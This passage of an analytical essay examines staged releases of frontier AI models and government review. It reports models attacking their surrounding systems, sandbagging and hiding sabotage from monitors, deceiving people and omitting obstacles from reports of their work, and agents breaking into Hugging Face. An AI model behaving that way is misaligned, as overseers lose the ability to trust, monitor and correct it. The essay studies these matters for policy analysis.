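OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.6 while Fable 5 was still unavailable. According to Techopedia, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly called Sam Altman to warn him against a public release without prior approval. *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) relays a report that Altman told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". In its announcement, OpenAI says only that it had told the government about the partners' participation.

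There was little legal basis for this. NDTV Profit reported that an executive order in early June had given officials and companies 60 days to agree on a voluntary framework under which the government could examine frontier models for up to 30 days before release. OpenAI complied before that framework existed.

OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company hoped to learn from the preview whether the safeguards constrained misuse and whether honest users could still work when a classifier might interrupt them. CAISI tested the model while company staff met officials. The government cleared the release on 7 July, and GPT-5.6 became public two days later. In Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" after the discussions with officials.

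### Astra, Argon and the release that OpenAI cancelled

By 1 September, after its August warning about Astra and the delays that followed, OpenAI was convinced that the model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, but that its safeguards were strong enough for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden cyber requests that used tricks to get past its safeguards, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also tested whether the models would attack the surrounding computer systems instead of solving a very hard task. Without its normal safeguards, Sol attempted an attack in 56 percent of these tests, and Astra never did.

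Astra was, however, harder to monitor than Sol, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). When instructed to evade its monitors, Astra could deliberately do badly in a test without being noticed and could sometimes hide sabotage. OpenAI responded by monitoring all external use in which Astra operates tools, so that the company could stop a suspicious task without withdrawing the model.

OpenAI released Astra to selected organisations on 3 September and promised it to paying customers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The general version would review and repair code but refuse to write working attacks. OpenAI limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to other defenders through its Daybreak programme.

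Google followed a similar plan with Gemini 4 Argon. On 30 September it restricted the model to governments and vetted partners in its Fairwind programme, who could not share or resell their access. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* reported that paying developers and subscribers to Google's most expensive plan would get access next, but that Google had set no date. They got it about two weeks later. Google tested its safeguards further in the meantime, according to Finance.ua's *Google відкрила глобальний доступ до ШІ-моделі Gemini 4 Argon*, and kept a version with fewer cyber restrictions for Fairwind members.

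GPT-6.1 Astra never reached a first stage. OpenAI had planned to release it in October, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare* reports that in internal tests the model deceived people more often than its predecessor did, and did not always describe its actions accurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had improved in other ways but did not stay within its authorisation reliably enough.

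Seven weeks later, on 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra to paying customers without a restricted stage. It was much better at cyberattacks than GPT-6 Astra. In one test, it ran code of its choice on the target in 53.5 percent of attempts, compared with 31.5 percent for the older model. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI tightened the default restrictions so much that the new model was less useful than the old one for permitted security work.

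### Whether evidence or the calendar opened the gates

OpenAI's clearest decisions to hold back a release came before any customer had access, when it delayed Astra and cancelled GPT-6.1. Once a limited stage had begun, the schedule seems to have mattered more. On the first day of the GPT-5.6 preview, OpenAI said it planned a general release in the coming weeks, and Astra's paying customers waited only days for access.

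A planned release date can still be a real gate if bad news can change it. The government supported the wider release of GPT-5.6 provided that the extra testing raised no concerns, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). But two weeks without bad news is weak evidence of safety. If people take 30 days on average to notice and report a failure, as in the earlier example, then after 13 days a developer will have heard of only 19 percent of the failures so far. The rule of three then gives an upper limit on the failure rate of about 16/n instead of 3/n. Close contact with 20 partners probably shortens the delay, but not for break-ins that the victims have yet to discover.

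Outside testers can sometimes produce useful evidence much faster. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, received GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October and reported its first findings four days later. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a version with the separate biological classifiers switched off, which rarely refused requests for help in evading screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused them all. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the update strengthened a second line of defence. OpenAI learned of the weakness without exposing any customer to it, so this was a case of learning by waiting.

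The standard for opening a gate is harder to judge from outside. OpenAI had held GPT-6.1 back partly because of how the model reported its work. OpenAI's system card says that GPT-6.2 was also more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles it had met. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that the two models otherwise performed similarly on most alignment tests. GPT-6.2 may well have been much better than GPT-6.1, but without a published limit for such omissions, an outsider cannot tell whether the model met the standard or OpenAI relaxed it.

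### What the first users could teach

Mythos Preview's partners had the longest restricted stage, but they used an earlier model without Fable 5's safeguards, so they could not use those two months to test how well the safeguards would hold. The report that led to the suspension concerned those safeguards. Amazon, which found the weakness, was already a launch partner, so finding it required access to the version intended for release rather than a large or unusual public.

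The preview of GPT-5.6 was better designed in this respect, because partners used the model with its safeguards on. It could show whether classifiers interrupted legitimate work, but much less about misuse, because 20 approved companies are a poor sample for that purpose. If one customer in a thousand would try to use a model for crime, the chance that a group of 20 ordinary customers includes even one of them is 2 percent, and vetting reduces it further.

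The preview also did not reveal the model's most worrying tendency to OpenAI. OpenAI designed the test in which Sol attacked surrounding systems only after GPT-5.6 was public and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

The stage for Mythos Preview makes more sense as a way to reduce harm than as a way to learn about the model. The running example has not included this reason for waiting, but it is easy to add. Suppose that the developer cannot withdraw the system and will learn nothing, but defenders can use the first period to repair software. Delay still gives up 0.2. If the repairs reduce the harm from a flawed system in the second period from 10 to d′, the delay is worthwhile when

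0.9 × 0.08 × (10 − d′) > 0.2,

which means that the repairs must prevent at least 28 percent of the harm. This assumes that they would come too late if everyone received the system at once.

The 10,000 weaknesses do not show whether Anthropic's partners achieved such a reduction, because finding a weakness protects nobody until someone repairs it. Anthropic said that checking, disclosing and repairing weaknesses had become the bottleneck. Competition also limited the head start, since Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. Admitting more organisations would help only if they could repair their software in that time.

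All three companies have since reserved their least restricted cyber tools for vetted users. Anthropic's later models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are again one model with different safeguards, and Anthropic offers the less restricted version only through its verification programmes (*Claude Mythos 5.2*). For these functions, staged deployment is now closer to permanent structured access. The arrangement resembles Acemoglu and Lensman's sandbox, in which less dangerous uses go ahead while the others wait, except that the companies have set no date for releasing the others.

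### Who used the exit

The government imposed the only withdrawal among these cases. Anthropic could carry it out at once because it controlled access to every copy, but it had no way to carry out the narrower order. A reliable nationality check would have let it keep the models available to Americans. This supports O'Brien and colleagues' advice to prepare partial corrections before release, although few developers would have thought to prepare a nationality check.

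Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that a narrow bypass should not be enough to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that the same standard would stop almost every new frontier release. This is an argument about false alarms. If an alarm goes off as often for sound systems as for flawed ones, the probability of a flaw is still 8 percent after it goes off. Anthropic found that older models could produce the same results, which suggests that this alarm was almost that uninformative.

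The government did, however, have a reasonable case for investigating. Fable 5's safeguards held back abilities that the older models did not have, so even a harmless bypass could have been an early sign of a more serious one. That justified testing the safeguards, but the tests could have been run without shutting down the service. The only benefit of the shutdown was the harm it might prevent in those 18 days. If a period in the running example lasts a year, 18 days of use bring a benefit of about 0.05, and a flawed system would do harm of about 0.5 in that time. Shutting down is then right only if the probability of a flaw is above 10 percent, or above 20 percent if the disruption causes a further loss of 0.05. A threat of sudden, permanent harm would lower these thresholds.

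Anthropic now wants to settle such questions in advance. It is drafting a scale for rating bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The rating depends on how much ability a bypass adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. The scale could supply the missing condition for a withdrawal, provided someone other than the developer does the rating.

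OpenAI decided not to start releasing GPT-6.1, which the theory predicts should take less evidence than withdrawing a model already in use. Its existing model, GPT-6 Astra, made that decision easier. If Astra already provides 80 percent of the benefit safely, the new model adds a benefit of only 0.2 per period, and the highest acceptable probability of a flaw falls from 10 percent to 2 percent. This also helps explain how OpenAI could hold back a model during intense competition. The decision is therefore weaker evidence of what a company would do without a comparable product to sell.

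Of the five cases, the handling of GPT-5.6 was closest to Guerreiro and colleagues' two-step policy, in which a regulator makes a decision after a limited trial. But that policy assumes a regulator with established powers. The request here was improvised, and a company could hardly refuse it after what had happened to Fable 5. In addition, much of the evidence came from CAISI's tests rather than the trial.

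Both companies disliked the process. OpenAI said that this kind of government access should not become the long-term default. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Lutnick defended the review of Fable 5 as a way to align the government and strengthen American leadership in AI. Neither aim is a test that a developer could prepare for.

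### Objections to limited access

Some critics object that nobody can judge a trial without knowing who takes part. OpenAI did not disclose the names or types of the roughly 20 organisations that first received GPT-5.6, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. Lauren McHugh Olende of IBM raised the same concern on the company's podcast. Anthropic did name its launch partners, but naming them does not make them representative, because large technology companies and banks have security teams that a small hospital lacks.

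Another objection is that early access strengthens organisations that are already strong. OpenAI partly agrees, complaining that the government's process kept its best tools from developers, businesses and defenders who needed them. Altman also apologised to users frustrated by Astra's staggered rollout. Anthropic replies that it chose partners whose software many others rely on, and estimates that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It accepts that hundreds of thousands of organisations will probably need such tools, and its second group of partners added water, power and healthcare providers.

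That is a good reason to begin with Microsoft or the Linux Foundation, whose repairs protect everyone who installs them, but a weaker reason to begin with a bank, which mainly protects itself. The developers also have a financial interest in who gets access. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI sees sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, so the company hopes to sell to the defenders it selects. Favouritism would be easier to detect if developers published their admission criteria and let applicants appeal to someone outside the company.

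Chris Hay, also of IBM, would prefer to put everything out in the open so that everyone can discover the real problems and developers can fix them. This approach relies entirely on learning by deploying, and it works poorly for published weights because nobody can recall them. It is more plausible for a hosted model, but attackers would also be looking for problems.

A developer can have outside evaluators check its evidence without widening access. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months. OpenAI may remove confidential information from Apollo's reports, but may not remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that they have less access than Altman promised in September.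 The agreements were signed a day before the release of GPT-6.2, too late to affect the decision to release it.

### What the five cases cannot show

No developer released an identical system to everyone at once for comparison. If attackers made little use of Fable 5, the reason may have been the two months of repairs, the classifiers or the 18-day suspension, or the danger may have been smaller than Anthropic feared. GPT-6.2 Astra went to paying customers without a restricted stage, but it is a poor comparison because it had tighter safeguards and followed a similar model that had been public for weeks.

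Nobody can observe attacks that did not happen, and four public releases are a very small sample. Even if none of them led to a serious attack, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the chance of one would still be 53 percent per release. Most of the published evidence also comes from the developers, who choose which tests to describe.

Developers could at least measure the value of a head start. A company with more qualified applicants than places could admit them in random order, then compare how many serious weaknesses the early and late groups had repaired by the general release. Anthropic's expansion from 50 organisations to 200 would have been large enough for a rough comparison if the company had drawn both groups from the same list. The comparison would probably understate the benefit, because an organisation's repairs also protect others that use its software.
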